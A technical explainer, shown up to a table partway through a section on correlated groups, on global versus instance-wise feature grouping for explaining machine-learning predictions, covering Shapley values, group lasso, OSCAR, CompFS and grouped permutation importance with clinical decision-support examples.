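# Instance-wise and global feature grouping: how each explains a model's predictions, and what this means for clinical decision support

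## What is a feature group, and what does it mean for a grouping to be global or instance-wise?

Feature grouping explains a machine-learning model's predictions by sorting its inputs, called features, into groups and reporting on each group instead of each feature. A feature might be a blood test result, a gene's expression level or a pixel. A global grouping uses the same groups for every example in the population. An instance-wise grouping assigns features to groups separately for each example, so two patients may get different groups from the same list of features. Both matter for clinical decision support, which is software that gives clinicians patient-specific information, such as a risk estimate, to help them make a decision.

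Models of this sort often take in more measurements than anyone can review one by one. One example is eCARTv5, an early-warning model that predicts whether a patient on a hospital ward will die there or move to intensive care within 24 hours. Churpek, Carey and colleagues (2025), in *Multicenter Development and Prospective Validation of eCARTv5*, trained it on 901,491 admissions, and the US Food and Drug Administration cleared it based on their results. It has 97 features, and many of them overlap. For example, the inputs include both the highest respiratory rate of the past 24 hours and trends in respiratory rate. They also include the concentration of oxygen that staff are delivering, which tends to go up when a patient struggles to breathe.

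Churpek and colleagues' ranking of the model's features has the highest respiratory rate first, then delivered oxygen, then the lowest systolic blood pressure of the past 24 hours, then heart rate. It isn't clear whether the top two entries are separate warnings or one breathing problem that appears twice, or where the other 93 features belong. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) describes the output of feature-by-feature methods on large models as overwhelming. Overlap between features is a bigger problem than the length of the list, because it also distorts the scores.

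### How overlap distorts single-feature scores

The Shapley value is a common way to score features for one prediction. It comes from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 for dividing a payout among cooperating players. The calculation needs a value function $v(S)$, a rule giving the model's output when only the features in the set $S$ are known. For a model with $M$ features that together make up the set $N$, the Shapley value of feature $j$ is

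$$\phi_j = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{j\}} \frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\bigl(v(S \cup \{j\}) - v(S)\bigr).$$

The bracket on the right is the change in output when $j$ is added to the features in $S$. The fraction is the share of all feature orderings in which exactly the features in $S$ come before $j$. So $\phi_j$ is the feature's average contribution over all orderings, and the values for all features add up to the difference between this prediction and the average prediction. For 97 features the sum has $2^{96}$ terms, so practical software approximates it.

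*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) uses a small model in which the distortion from correlated features is easy to compute. The model is $f(x) = x_1 + 2x_2 + 3x_3$, and each feature has mean 0 and variance 1. In the example to explain, all three features equal 1, so the prediction is 6 against an average of 0. If the features are independent, their Shapley values are 1, 2 and 3. Now let $x_2$ and $x_3$ have correlation $\rho$, and let the value function replace each missing feature with its expected value given the known ones. Learning $x_2$ before $x_3$ changes the prediction by $2 + 3\rho$, because $x_2$ is also evidence about $x_3$. Learning it after $x_3$ changes the prediction by only $2 - 2\rho$. The Shapley value of $x_2$ is the average of these two changes, $2 + \rho/2$. At a correlation of 0.8, the three Shapley values are 1, 2.4 and 2.6.

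The pair still totals 5, but its members now look nearly equal. With ten near-copies instead of two, a strong signal would be split into ten weak ones, each ranked low. Jullum, Redelmeier and Aas (2021), in *groupShapley*, give as a main reason for grouping that highly dependent features split their joint contribution, which leaves the reader with many small Shapley values.

Training can also make the scores of individual features somewhat arbitrary. If $x_2$ and $x_3$ are near-copies, then the models $x_1 + 5x_2$ and $x_1 + 5x_3$ make almost identical predictions, but a method that credits only the features a model uses will give all 5 points to $x_2$ in the first model and to $x_3$ in the second. The review *Explainable artificial intelligence in anesthesiology prediction models* (2026) warns of this problem for serum creatinine and eGFR (an estimate of kidney function that laboratories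 calculate from creatinine), and for systolic and mean arterial blood pressure. Scoring the pair together avoids the problem because the pair's score is 5 in either model.

### Membership and score are separate choices

Feature groups can be the same for everyone or differ between individuals. Separately, a group's score, which measures how much the group matters, can describe one prediction or an average over the population. People often confuse these two distinctions, partly because the word "global" is used for both. Molnar, Casalicchio and Bischl (2020), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, apply it to what the scores describe. They call an explanation local if it explains an individual prediction and global if it describes how the model behaves on average. Masoomi, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Instance-wise Feature Grouping*, call groups global if they are the same for every sample,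 and this is the only sense that "global grouping" has.

Both fixed and instance-wise groups can be scored for one prediction or over a population, though one of these four combinations takes extra work. groupShapley scores fixed groups for one prediction by putting them in place of single features in the Shapley formula. *Grouped Feature Importance and Combined Features Effect Plot* (Au, Herbinger and colleagues, 2021) scores fixed groups over a population by shuffling a group's values among examples and recording how much the model's error grows. The group Interpreter, from Masoomi and colleagues, learns different groups for each example and picks out the most important ones.

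When groups vary between examples, someone has to match them across examples before computing a population score. If one patient's second group is lactate and heart rate, and another's is age and sodium, an average score for "group two" is meaningless. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) gives an example from cosmology, in which a model forms its own groups of pixels on each map of the sky's mass. The researchers used pixel intensity to label groups as voids or clusters, which let them average the scores for each type. Both types weighed more heavily in predicting the universe's matter density than in predicting how clumpy the matter is, though these averages depend on the labels the researchers chose.

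| | Score describes one prediction | Score describes the population |
|---|---|---|
| **Global grouping** | groupShapley, from Jullum and colleagues | Grouped permutation importance, in Au and colleagues |
| **Instance-wise grouping** | The group Interpreter, from Masoomi and colleagues | No score until someone matches groups across examples, as in *Sum-of-Parts* |

Fixed groups can carry a different score for each patient, as the top left cell shows. In the three-feature model, $x_2$ and $x_3$ can form a fixed group. For the example with values (1, 1, 1), the group adds 5 to the prediction and $x_1$ adds 1. For an example with values (3, 1, −1), the group subtracts 1 and $x_1$ adds 3. A hospital can therefore get patient-specific explanations from fixed groups.

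Instance-wise grouping offers something new only where features belong together in one patient and apart in another, so evidence for it has to come from such cases. Chen, Song and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Explain*, built a synthetic dataset in which the first feature determines whether the outcome depends on features 2 to 5 or on features 6 to 9. This is a good test of whether a method can select different features for different examples, but it doesn't require instance-wise grouping. One fixed grouping, with feature 1, features 2 to 5 and features 6 to 9 as its three groups, fits every example, and only the groups' scores need to change.

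### Three reasons to put features together

Redundancy is overlap in information, and the usual tool for measuring it is mutual information. For two quantities $X$ and $Y$ this is

$$I(X;Y) = \mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{p(X,Y)}{p(X)\,p(Y)}\right],$$

the average log-ratio between their joint probability and the probability they would have if they were independent. It is zero when they are independent, and it grows as knowledge of one removes more uncertainty about the other. Masoomi and colleagues use it to separate redundancy about the inputs from redundancy about the outcome. Two markers of infection might each carry detail that the other lacks, and so not be redundant as descriptions of the patient. If one of them adds nothing about the patient's chance of deteriorating once the other is known, it is still redundant for the prediction.

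Features interact when their joint effect on the prediction differs from the sum of their separate effects. For example, a drug dose may be harmless unless kidney function is poor. Features share meaning when they describe the same subject, regardless of how their values are related. *Enhancing the Interpretability of Rule-based Explanations through Information Retrieval* (2025) combines the clinical variables "smoker", "former smoker" and "current smoker" into one factor, and four radiotherapy techniques into another.

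These reasons can lead to different but valid groupings of the same data. Suppose a model has five inputs: creatinine, eGFR, potassium, systolic pressure and mean arterial pressure. It adds extra risk when creatinine is high and systolic pressure is low. Grouping by redundancy puts creatinine with eGFR and the two pressures together, and leaves potassium alone. Grouping by interaction puts creatinine with systolic pressure. Grouping by meaning might separate the blood tests from the vital signs.

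A measure designed to find one kind of feature group can miss another kind. In *A General Algorithm for Detecting Higher-Order Interactions via Random Sequential Additions*, Shamail and McWhite (2025) made one dataset in which two independent features jointly determine the outcome ($X_1^3 X_2$ plus noise) and another in which one feature is a noisy cube of the other. Correlation and mutual information between the features found the redundant pair but missed the interacting pair. Interaction scores derived from Shapley values did the reverse. The datasets are tiny and artificial, but the result is what we would expect from the definitions. *A Rigorous Information-Theoretic Definition of Redundancy and Relevancy in Feature Selection* (2021) reaches a similar conclusion with other toy systems, in which independent features could be informative only in combination and dependent features were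 not always redundant. An analyst who clusters a hospital's variables by correlation therefore can't assume that the variables in a cluster act together.

Shamail and McWhite propose scoring each pair of features on a single scale from −1, for pure interaction, to +1, for pure redundancy. But one score can't describe a pair that is redundant when some third feature is known and interacts when it isn't. In *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions*, Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues (2026) measure redundancy and synergy separately. They calculate how much a feature reduces the model's error with every possible set of other known features. The smallest reduction is the feature's unique value. Its redundancy is the reduction it achieves alone minus the smallest reduction. Its synergy, the part that appears only in combination with other features, is the largest reduction minus the reduction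 it achieves alone.

Aghilar and colleagues' test case is a model that outputs whether the number of ones among three random binary inputs is odd. Knowing one or two of the inputs doesn't help predict the output, but knowing all three determines it, so each input has unique value 0, redundancy 0 and synergy 1/2. Standard pairwise interaction scores are either zero, despite the three-way interaction, or plus or minus 1/4, despite there being no pair effects. Aghilar and colleagues prove this only for this kind of model, in which all the interaction is among three or more features. How often clinical models behave this way is an empirical question.

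### Explaining the model or describing the data

A value function has to specify what happens to the features that are not in the set $S$. The marginal version draws them from the population without regard to the known features:

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S, X'_{\bar S})\bigr],$$

where $X'_{\bar S}$ stands for the values drawn for the missing features. The conditional version draws them from cases that match what is known:

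$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\bigr].$$

Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, note that the two yield the same Shapley values only when the features are independent.

Chen and colleagues trained a linear model on survey data from 25,535 people to predict death within five years from age, income, systolic blood pressure and waist circumference. They left out body mass index, then calculated its Shapley value. The marginal value was zero, but the conditional value was nonzero because body mass index is correlated with features that the model does use. The conditional result is wrong as an account of the model, but reasonable as a description of which measurements carry information about mortality. The marginal version can feed the model combinations that no patient could have, such as a mean arterial pressure above the systolic pressure.

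Chen and colleagues recommend marginal scores for explaining the model and conditional scores for exploring relationships in the data. They simulated loan applicants who reset their highest-scoring features to the average, and the model's predicted risk of default fell much further when they ranked the features by marginal scores. In a leukemia dataset where they had simulated drug response from 40 of 1,000 genes, conditional scores identified more of the 40. Both tests used linear models, so the size of the advantage may differ for a model like eCARTv5, but the reasoning still applies. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) gives the same advice.

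For clinical software, "why did the system flag this patient?" is a question about the model, so a good answer has to be faithful, meaning that it reports what the model uses. Two methods in the table need care here. groupShapley as published uses the conditional version, so a group that the model ignores can still get a score through its correlation with other groups. The group Interpreter trains its own classifier from labelled data. Masoomi and colleagues state that their focus is selecting features, not explaining an existing model, though they describe how to adapt the method to do that.

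Well-chosen groups can make the choice of value function matter less. If every group is independent of the others, the two value functions agree for any combination of whole groups, whatever the correlations inside them. In the three-feature example, the correlated pair scores 5 under both. Au and colleagues point out more generally that grouping can restore the independence that many explanation methods assume. Hospital data probably don't allow such independent groups, because illness tends to disturb many organs at once.

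### Masks and relaxed sampling

Methods that choose features or groups for each example usually use a mask, a list of yes/no choices that determines which features a model receives. In *Learning to Explain*, one neural network takes an example and produces a mask that keeps $k$ features, and another predicts the original model's output from those features alone. Training the two together raises a lower bound on the mutual information between the kept features and the output.

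The obstacle is that neural networks learn by gradient descent, which adjusts each weight according to how a small change in it would alter the error. A yes/no choice gives no such signal. A small change in the weights usually leaves the mask as it was, and now and then flips an entry outright. Relaxed sampling gets around this by training with fractions that are close to yes or no. The common version, Gumbel-softmax, takes the probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_d$ of $d$ options, adds a random number $G_i$ from a fixed distribution to each log-probability to get a total $a_i = \log p_i + G_i$, and turns the totals into weights that sum to 1:

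$$C_i = \frac{e^{a_i/\tau}}{e^{a_1/\tau} + \dots + e^{a_d/\tau}}.$$

The noise makes the choice random, but more likely options win more often. Lowering the temperature $\tau$ moves the winning option's weight closer to 1. Suppose two options have probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, and their noise values are 0.1 and 0.9. The second option wins, with a weight of 0.60 at temperature 1 and 0.98 at temperature 0.1. At both temperatures, the weight changes smoothly with the probabilities, so gradient descent can adjust them. Chen, Song and colleagues choose features by drawing $k$ such weight vectors and keeping the largest weight that each feature receives. A method can form groups by treating the groups as the options and making one draw per feature.

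Chen, Song and colleagues fix the temperature at 0.1, as do Masoomi and colleagues. A low temperature brings the fractions close to yes/no choices but makes the training signal more erratic. Some leakage remains even at this temperature. During training, a feature with a weight of 0.02 still faintly reaches the predicting network, although the final explanation lists it as left out.

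## How are groups that hold for a whole population chosen or discovered?

An analyst chooses a global grouping once, and every later explanation uses it. Experts can sometimes name the groups from what they already know. If they can't, the analyst can derive the groups from correlations in the data, from a predictive model that groups its inputs during training, or from the explanations of an existing model.

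### Groups from experts and from correlations

Experts can group features most easily by data source. Imrie, Norcliffe and colleagues (2022) note in *Composite Feature Selection Using Deep Ensembles* that one instrument often measures many features together, and that people then want to know which instruments give the most useful measurements. A hospital could likewise group its inputs into bedside monitoring, laboratory tests and nursing records to learn which source is most useful.

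Grouping by organ system is closer to how clinicians talk about patients. It would put eCARTv5's respiratory rate and delivered oxygen in a respiratory group, and blood pressure and heart rate in a circulatory one. Some features fit more than one system, though. Patients breathe faster when their lungs are failing, but also when acid builds up in the blood, as can happen in kidney failure. A partition puts each feature in only one group, so some of the signal from kidney failure would be counted in the respiratory group.

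In psychiatry, features can be grouped by symptom domain. In *Partitioned feature selection*, Shaha, Al Farid and colleagues (2026) sorted the 25 questions of the Burns Depression Checklist, a self-report questionnaire, into four domains: thoughts and feelings (10 questions), activities and personal relationships (7), physical symptoms (5) and suicidal urges (3). Experts compared the wording of the questions and discussed any that might fit two domains until they agreed. Shaha and colleagues claim that the groups are clinically meaningful, but not that this partition is statistically the best one.

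When there is no expert grouping, analysts usually cluster features by correlation. A common procedure starts with each feature in its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two most similar clusters until no two are similar enough to merge. The analyst has to choose the cutoff and how to measure similarity between clusters. Suppose the cutoff is 0.6, and the correlation is 0.7 between features A and B, 0.7 between B and C, and only 0.2 between A and C. If one pair above the cutoff is enough to merge two clusters, all three features end up together, but if every pair has to pass the cutoff, either A or C stays on its own.

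Neither the outcome nor the model enters this calculation, so correlation clusters can miss interactions, as correlation did in Shamail and McWhite's datasets.

### Group lasso and OSCAR

Some forms of regression bring the outcome into the choice. The lasso is a linear regression with a penalty on the sum of the absolute values of its coefficients. The penalty drives some coefficients to exactly zero, which drops those features from the model. Group lasso, which Ming Yuan and Yi Lin introduced in 2006, keeps or drops whole groups that the analyst has defined. It chooses the coefficients $\beta$ to minimise

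$$\tfrac{1}{2}\|y - X\beta\|_2^2 + \lambda \sum_{g} \sqrt{p_g}\,\|\beta_g\|_2 .$$

Here $y$ contains the outcomes, $X$ the features, and $\beta_g$ the coefficients of the $p_g$ features in group $g$. The norm $\|\beta_g\|_2$ is the square root of the sum of the group's squared coefficients. The number $\lambda$ sets the penalty's strength, and the factor $\sqrt{p_g}$ offsets the advantage large groups get from having more coefficients to fit.

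When the features are uncorrelated and suitably scaled, group lasso multiplies each group's ordinary regression coefficients $b_g$ by $1 - \lambda\sqrt{p_g}/\|b_g\|_2$, or sets them to zero if that factor is negative. Suppose $\lambda\sqrt{p_g}$ is 2. A group with coefficients 3 and 4 has a norm of 5, so they shrink to 1.8 and 2.4. A group with coefficients 0.6 and 0.8 has a norm of 1, so both become zero. A group with coefficients 5 and 0.1 keeps both, even though the second feature has almost no effect. When group lasso keeps a group, that is therefore only weak evidence that any particular feature in it matters.

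Group lasso also can't correct a bad grouping, because it takes the groups as given. OSCAR, which Howard Bondell and Brian Reich published in 2008, forms groups as it fits the regression. It minimises

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\|y - X\beta\|_2^2 + \lambda\Bigl(\sum_j |\beta_j| + c\sum_{j<k}\max(|\beta_j|, |\beta_k|)\Bigr).$$

The first sum in the brackets is the lasso penalty. The second, weighted by $c$, adds up the larger absolute coefficient from each pair of features. This pulls coefficients together until some features have coefficients of exactly equal size, and those features form a group.

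The near-copies $x_2$ and $x_3$ from the previous section show why this works. A model can give one a coefficient of 5 and the other 0, or give both 2.5, with almost no change in its predictions. The lasso penalty on the pair is 5 either way, but OSCAR's pair term is $5c$ for the uneven split and $2.5c$ for the even one, so equal coefficients are penalised less. Since the penalty uses absolute values, OSCAR can also group creatinine with eGFR, which falls as creatinine rises.

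Unrelated features can also receive equal coefficients. In the same uncorrelated setting as above, coefficients of 3 and 2.8 become equal once $\lambda c$ exceeds 0.2. The grouping also depends on the units, so analysts standardise the features first.

Both methods produce a linear model of the outcome. An analyst could fit them to an existing model's predictions instead, but the groups would then be faithful to that model only as far as a linear model can approximate it. Neither method can find an interaction unless the analyst adds it to the list of features.

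### CompFS: groups from an ensemble of selectors

Imrie and colleagues designed CompFS for cases where features interact and nobody can specify the groups in advance. It searches for several small groups that each help predict the outcome in a different way. A feature may belong to more than one group or to none, so the groups need not partition the features.

CompFS trains several selectors at the same time, one for each possible group. Selector $i$ has a gate for every feature, and the gate for feature $k$ opens with probability $\pi_{k,i}$. An open gate passes on the feature's value, while a closed gate substitutes the feature's average, because zero may be a meaningful value. Training uses relaxed sampling, so gates can be partly open. The gate probabilities are the same for every example, unlike the masks in *Learning to Explain*, so the groups are global.

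A small network in each selector turns the gated features into a list of numbers $z_i$. The overall prediction comes from a sum,

$$\hat{y} = \rho\Bigl(\sum_i W_i z_i + b_i\Bigr),$$

where $W_i$ and $b_i$ are learned weights and $\rho$ converts the total into, for example, a probability. The selectors' outputs meet only in this sum, and this pushes interacting features into the same group. If one selector receives only $x_1$ and another only $x_2$, adding their outputs can't produce the product $x_1x_2$.

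Training minimises a loss with four parts:

$$\sum_i \bigl(\ell(y, \hat{y}_i) + \beta\,\bar{\pi}_i^2\bigr) + \beta_E\,\ell(y, \hat{y}) + \beta_R \sum_{i<j} \pi_i \cdot \pi_j .$$

The function $\ell$ measures prediction error, $\hat{y}_i$ is selector $i$'s own prediction, and $\bar{\pi}_i$ is its average gate probability. The constants $\beta$, $\beta_E$ and $\beta_R$ set the balance between the parts. The first part rewards the accuracy of each selector alone, and the third rewards the accuracy of all selectors together.

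The second part penalises group size. Because it squares the average, it penalises several small groups less than one large one. Suppose there are 10 features and the selectors fully open six gates in total. Two groups of three give a penalty of $0.3^2 + 0.3^2 = 0.18$, while one group of six gives $0.6^2 = 0.36$. Simply counting open gates would give six in both cases. The fourth part penalises overlap, because otherwise every selector would tend to pick the same features. A feature that is certain to be in two groups adds 1 to the sum. After training, each selector's group consists of the features whose probability in that selector exceeds a cutoff.

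Imrie and colleagues tested CompFS on four synthetic datasets with 500 features and 20,000 training examples. They allowed it up to five groups and repeated each experiment ten times. To score the results, they took the best-matching discovered group for each true group and divided the number of features the two shared by the number in either. They then added up these values and divided the sum by the number of true or discovered groups, whichever was larger, so a perfect grouping scores 1. For comparison, they scored an oracle that has exactly the right features but puts them all in one group.

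| Outcome is positive if | True groups | CompFS | Oracle | Wrong features among those CompFS selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1 > 0.55$ or $x_2 > 0.55$ | {1}, {2} | 0.91 | 0.50 | 0% |
| $x_1x_2 > 0.3$ or $x_3x_4 > 0.3$ | {1, 2}, {3, 4} | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0% |
| $x_1x_2 > 0.3$ or $x_1x_3 > 0.3$ | {1, 2}, {1, 3} | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0% |
| $x_1x_4 > 0.3$ or $x_7x_{10} > 0.3$, with features strongly correlated in threes | {1, 4}, {7, 10} | 0.47 | 0.50 | 52% |

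The second row shows the advantage over linear methods. Neither lasso nor group lasso found any of the four relevant features, even though group lasso was given every individual feature and every pair as candidate groups. In the third row, CompFS usually returned features 1, 2 and 3 as a single group. The penalty on overlap discourages putting feature 1 in two groups, and one selector can handle both products.

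The last row is the most relevant to hospital data, which contain many near-duplicate features. In that test, about half the features CompFS selected were wrong, and its groups were no better than the oracle's single group. The problem was milder in a test with molecules, where the true rule involved carbonyl and ether groups. CompFS sometimes selected esters, which aren't in the rule but contain both, yet it still scored 0.62, against 0.50 for the oracle.

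Imrie and colleagues also applied CompFS to METABRIC, a dataset of 1,980 breast cancer samples, to predict whether a tumour has progesterone receptors from the activity of 489 genes. They measured accuracy with the AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. A neural network using all 489 genes reached 0.869. CompFS reached 0.830 with 25 genes, and a similar method that doesn't form groups reached 0.843, also with 25, so grouping reduced accuracy only slightly.

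It is harder to judge whether the groups are biologically correct, because nobody knows the true groups. The researchers found published support for all but one of the selected genes, and for interactions within the groups, such as between BMP6 and SMAD3. But they looked for this support after seeing the groups, and because so much has been published on cancer genes, random groups of them might also contain some known interactions.

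### Groups from many single-prediction explanations

A hospital that already has a model can look for groups of features in explanations of the model's predictions. If two features often get large scores for the same predictions, the model may be using them together.

Vouk, Guid and Robnik-Šikonja (2023), in *Feature construction using explanations of individual predictions*, look for groups of features that recur across explanations of individual predictions. They compute Shapley-based feature scores for a set of predictions, usually those for the rarer outcome. For each prediction, they rescale the absolute scores to add up to 1, then collect features from the largest score down until the total passes a threshold. These features form a candidate group. They repeat this with several thresholds, pool the candidate groups from all predictions, and discard those that occur rarely.

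The worked example has 2,000 cases and six yes/no features, $A_1$ to $A_6$. If $A_1$ is 0, the outcome is positive when $A_2$ and $A_3$ are both 1. If $A_1$ is 1, the outcome is positive when $A_4$ and $A_5$ are both 1. $A_6$ has no effect. In one positive case with $A_1 = 0$, the largest rescaled scores were 0.325 for $A_3$, 0.321 for $A_2$ and 0.229 for $A_1$. A threshold of 0.6 gives the group $\{A_2, A_3\}$, and a threshold of 0.7 adds $A_1$. Over all 489 positive cases, the lower threshold produced $\{A_2, A_3\}$ 249 times and $\{A_4, A_5\}$ 237 times. The higher threshold produced $\{A_1, A_2, A_3\}$ 187 times and $\{A_1, A_4, A_5\}$ 180 times.

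Pooling explanations of single predictions produces global groups but discards the information about which cases each group came from. In this example, every patient would get both groups, although only one determines the outcome for any given patient. $A_1$ also belongs to both groups, so a partition would have to separate it from the other features in one of them.

Features can co-occur without interacting. Vouk and colleagues warn that strongly correlated features may get large scores together, and one of their synthetic datasets shows that this can also happen without correlation. Its four relevant features match the outcome in 90%, 80%, 70% and 60% of cases and don't interact. The method still reported groups, such as the two strongest features, because both were often important.

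The groups serve as a shortlist for building new features, such as "$A_1 = 0$ and $A_2 = 1$ and $A_3 = 1$", which are then tested for how well each predicts the outcome. Adding all types of new features made decision trees more accurate on 20 of 30 real datasets. The shortlist is therefore useful for building features, but this result is only indirect evidence about the original model, because a new feature can help a simple tree even if that model never combined the feature's parts.

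Moradi (2025), in *Community Detection on Model Explanation Graphs for Explainable AI*, builds a graph instead of a list. Each feature is a node, and the default weight of the edge between features $i$ and $j$ is

$$w_{ij} = \frac{\sum_s |\phi_{si}|\,|\phi_{sj}|}{\sqrt{\sum_s \phi_{si}^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_s \phi_{sj}^2}},$$

where $\phi_{si}$ is the score of feature $i$ in prediction $s$. The method keeps an edge only if each feature is among the other's strongest neighbours, typically the top 10 to 30. A community detection algorithm then divides the graph into clusters with more weight inside them than chance would produce. This gives a partition, and repeating the process on resampled data shows how stable it is.

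Redundancy and interaction both strengthen these edges, so a cluster could reflect either. The following examples assume features with standard normal distributions and marginal Shapley values. If a model adds two independent features together, their edge weight is $2/\pi$, or about 0.64. If their correlation is 0.8, the weight rises to 0.85. If the model instead multiplies two independent features, the weight is 1, because they share the credit equally in every prediction.

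On synthetic data with planted groups, Moradi compared the recovered partitions with the true ones using the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for a perfect match and about 0 for a random one. The explanation graph scored 0.78, a graph of Shapley interaction scores 0.69, and clustering by raw feature correlations 0.52. It makes sense that raw correlations did worse than the two graphs built from explanations, because some planted groups had uncorrelated members. These results need replication, because Moradi doesn't name the real datasets and the reference list contains unfinished placeholders.

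### Checks on a candidate grouping

Whatever its origin, a candidate group can be a poor one. Wang, Katta and colleagues (2026), in *LUCID*, propose two diagnostics based on how well features predict each other. For a group $G$ with $d$ members, the first is

$$R^2_G = 1 - \frac{1}{d}\sum_{j \in G} \frac{\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Var}(X_j \mid X_{-G})]}{\mathrm{Var}(X_j)},$$

where $X_{-G}$ stands for all features outside the group. This outside predictability is the average share of a member's variance that the other features in the dataset account for. If it is high, the group adds little that the rest of the data doesn't already contain. The second diagnostic, within-group predictability, is

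$$R^2_{G,\text{within}} = 1 - \frac{1}{d}\sum_{j \in G} \frac{\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Var}(X_j \mid X_{-j})]}{\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Var}(X_j \mid X_{-G})]},$$

where $X_{-j}$ stands for all features except $j$. It is the share of the remaining variance that disappears once the other members are known too. For the near-copies $x_2$ and $x_3$ with a correlation of 0.8, and an independent $x_1$ outside the group, outside predictability is 0 and within-group predictability is 0.64.

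Wang and colleagues calculated both for 8,645 hourly bike rental records from 2011, using hour, working day, temperature, humidity and season as features.

| Candidate group | Outside predictability | Within-group predictability |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature, humidity and season | 0.095 | 0.410 |
| Temperature and season | 0.198 | 0.450 |
| Season and humidity | 0.298 | 0.054 |
| Humidity and temperature | 0.482 | 0.190 |

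Season and temperature make a good group because they share a lot of information that the other features lack. Temperature and humidity make a worse group, partly because season is outside it and predicts temperature well. Humidity and season barely help to predict each other once the other features are known. Adding humidity to season and temperature lowers outside predictability to 0.095 and keeps within-group predictability at 0.410, so the three weather features also make a good group.

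These diagnostics would be the same for any model trained on the data, because they describe only the inputs. They would also give a low within-group score to two independent features that a model multiplies, even though an analyst interested in interactions would want those features in the same group. Wang and colleagues present the diagnostics as aids to judgement that don't replace subject knowledge.

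Shaha and colleagues checked their four depression domains differently, by comparing them with random groups. Their method scores each question within its domain using four standard feature selection techniques, weights the scores by how closely the domain tracks overall severity, and keeps the top-ranked questions. Of the 25 questions, it kept 21 when applied to 1,226 students in Bangladesh and 23 when applied to a public dataset of 2,500 people. They then randomly regrouped the questions ten times, keeping the group sizes the same, and ran the method again on each grouping. For each grouping, they trained 16 classifiers to predict depression severity and recorded the best accuracy on validation data.

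| | Clinical domains | Random groupings, mean (range) | Random groupings that did better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 90.76% | 90.27% (87.50–92.94%) | 3 of 10 |
| Public dataset | 91.47% | 88.61% (87.20–90.93%) | 0 of 10 |

The predictive value of the clinical domains therefore varied between the datasets. Among the students, their average advantage was about one person in a validation set of 184. In the public dataset it was about 11 people out of 375, which is more convincing. But if the grouping made no difference, the clinical grouping would still rank first of the eleven about once in eleven tries. The comparison also slightly favoured the clinical domains, because the researchers kept the number of questions that worked best for those domains on the same validation data.

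Two other results from the study conflict with the random regrouping test, in which the domains seemed to help more in the public dataset than among the students. Among the students, questions in the same domain had a mean correlation of 0.422, against 0.329 for questions in different domains. In the public dataset the difference was much smaller, at 0.186 against 0.173. When the researchers added the parts of their method one at a time, introducing the domains raised accuracy by 2.17 percentage points among the students but did not raise it in the public dataset.

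A more basic limitation is that the severity labels come from the same questionnaires as the features. Each answer scores from 0 to 4 and the total determines the label, so all 25 answers together give the label exactly. With 21 or 23 questions kept, the grouping could affect accuracy only through which four or two were left out. Shaha and colleagues acknowledge that they predict a questionnaire score, not a diagnosis, and recommend repeating the work with severity ratings from clinicians.

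## How is the importance of a fixed group measured?

The basic way to score a fixed group, over a population or for one patient's prediction, is to remove it from the model and see what changes. There are several ways to do this, and they can rank the same groups in opposite orders.

### Shuffling a group or retraining without it

The cheapest way to take a feature away from a finished model is to shuffle its values among patients, so that each patient keeps their own age and blood pressure but gets someone else's creatinine. Grouped permutation importance does this to a whole group $G$:

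$$\text{GPFI}_G = \mathbb{E}\bigl[L(f(\tilde{X}_G, X_{-G}), Y)\bigr] - \mathbb{E}\bigl[L(f(X), Y)\bigr].$$

Here $L$ measures error, $\tilde{X}_G$ contains the group's values from a randomly chosen patient, and $X_{-G}$ contains the original patient's values for all other features. The shuffled values all come from the same patient, so shuffling preserves the relationships between features within the group.

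Suppose two blood tests are near-copies of each other, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The outcome is 5 times the value they share, and the model predicts it almost perfectly by adding 2.5 times each test. Shuffling one test across patients leaves half of the prediction intact and raises the mean squared error by 12.5. Shuffling both together, so that each patient receives both values from the same other patient, raises it by 50, because doubling an error quadruples its square. The two individual scores add up to only 25, half of the pair's importance. If the two values come from different patients, their errors partly cancel and the increase is only 37.5.

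Retraining understates the importance of each test even more than shuffling does. If the analyst deletes one test and trains a new model, that model puts a weight of 5 on the other test and loses almost no accuracy, so each test scores about 0. Deleting both raises the error by 25. This is half the increase from shuffling them, because the retrained model predicts the average outcome for everyone, while the original model makes extreme predictions based on another patient's results. Analysts can compare the two methods' rankings, but not the raw sizes of their scores.

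Au and colleagues define five scores for groups along these lines.

| Score | Calculation | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Grouped permutation importance | Shuffle the group and keep everything else | How much does this model rely on the group when it has all the others? |
| Group-only permutation importance | Shuffle everything, then shuffle everything except the group, and compare the errors | How much accuracy does this model get from the group alone? |
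| Leave one group out | Delete the group and retrain | Could we stop collecting these features without losing accuracy? |
| Leave one group in | Train on the group alone and compare with always guessing the average | How well could we predict from these features alone? |
| Grouped Shapley importance | Average the accuracy the group adds over all orders in which groups could join | What is each group's share of the accuracy? |

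The last score applies the Shapley formula to groups instead of features. Its value function is the group-only or leave-one-group-in score of a set of groups, so the groups' shares add up to the score for all the groups together. The leave-one-group-in score is useful when a measurement is expensive, and Au and colleagues give the example of adding functional imaging to a diagnosis.

These questions can have different answers even for a single feature. Au and colleagues trained a random forest to predict babies' birthweight and treated the mother's weight as a group of its own. The mother's weight ranked first on four of the five scores but was not in the top three on the leave-one-group-in score, where the presence of uterine irritability ranked first. The mother's weight was therefore useful mainly in combination with other features, although the scores in this dataset were small and some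 of the lower rankings may be noise.

### When groups are correlated with each other

The choice of score matters most when two groups carry the same information. Au and colleagues simulated 1,000 cases with three groups of ten features. Group 1 contains noisy versions of a hidden variable $U$, group 2 is a near-copy of group 1, and group 3 reflects an independent variable $V$. The outcome is $2U + V$ plus a little noise, and the model is a support vector machine. The scores are differences in mean squared error.

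| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group-only permutation | 6.04 | 5.90 | 1.76 |
| Grouped permutation | 2.64 | 2.57 | 1.75 |
| Grouped Shapley | 4.12 | 4.01 | 1.54 |
| Leave one group in | 3.93 | 3.93 | 0.58 |
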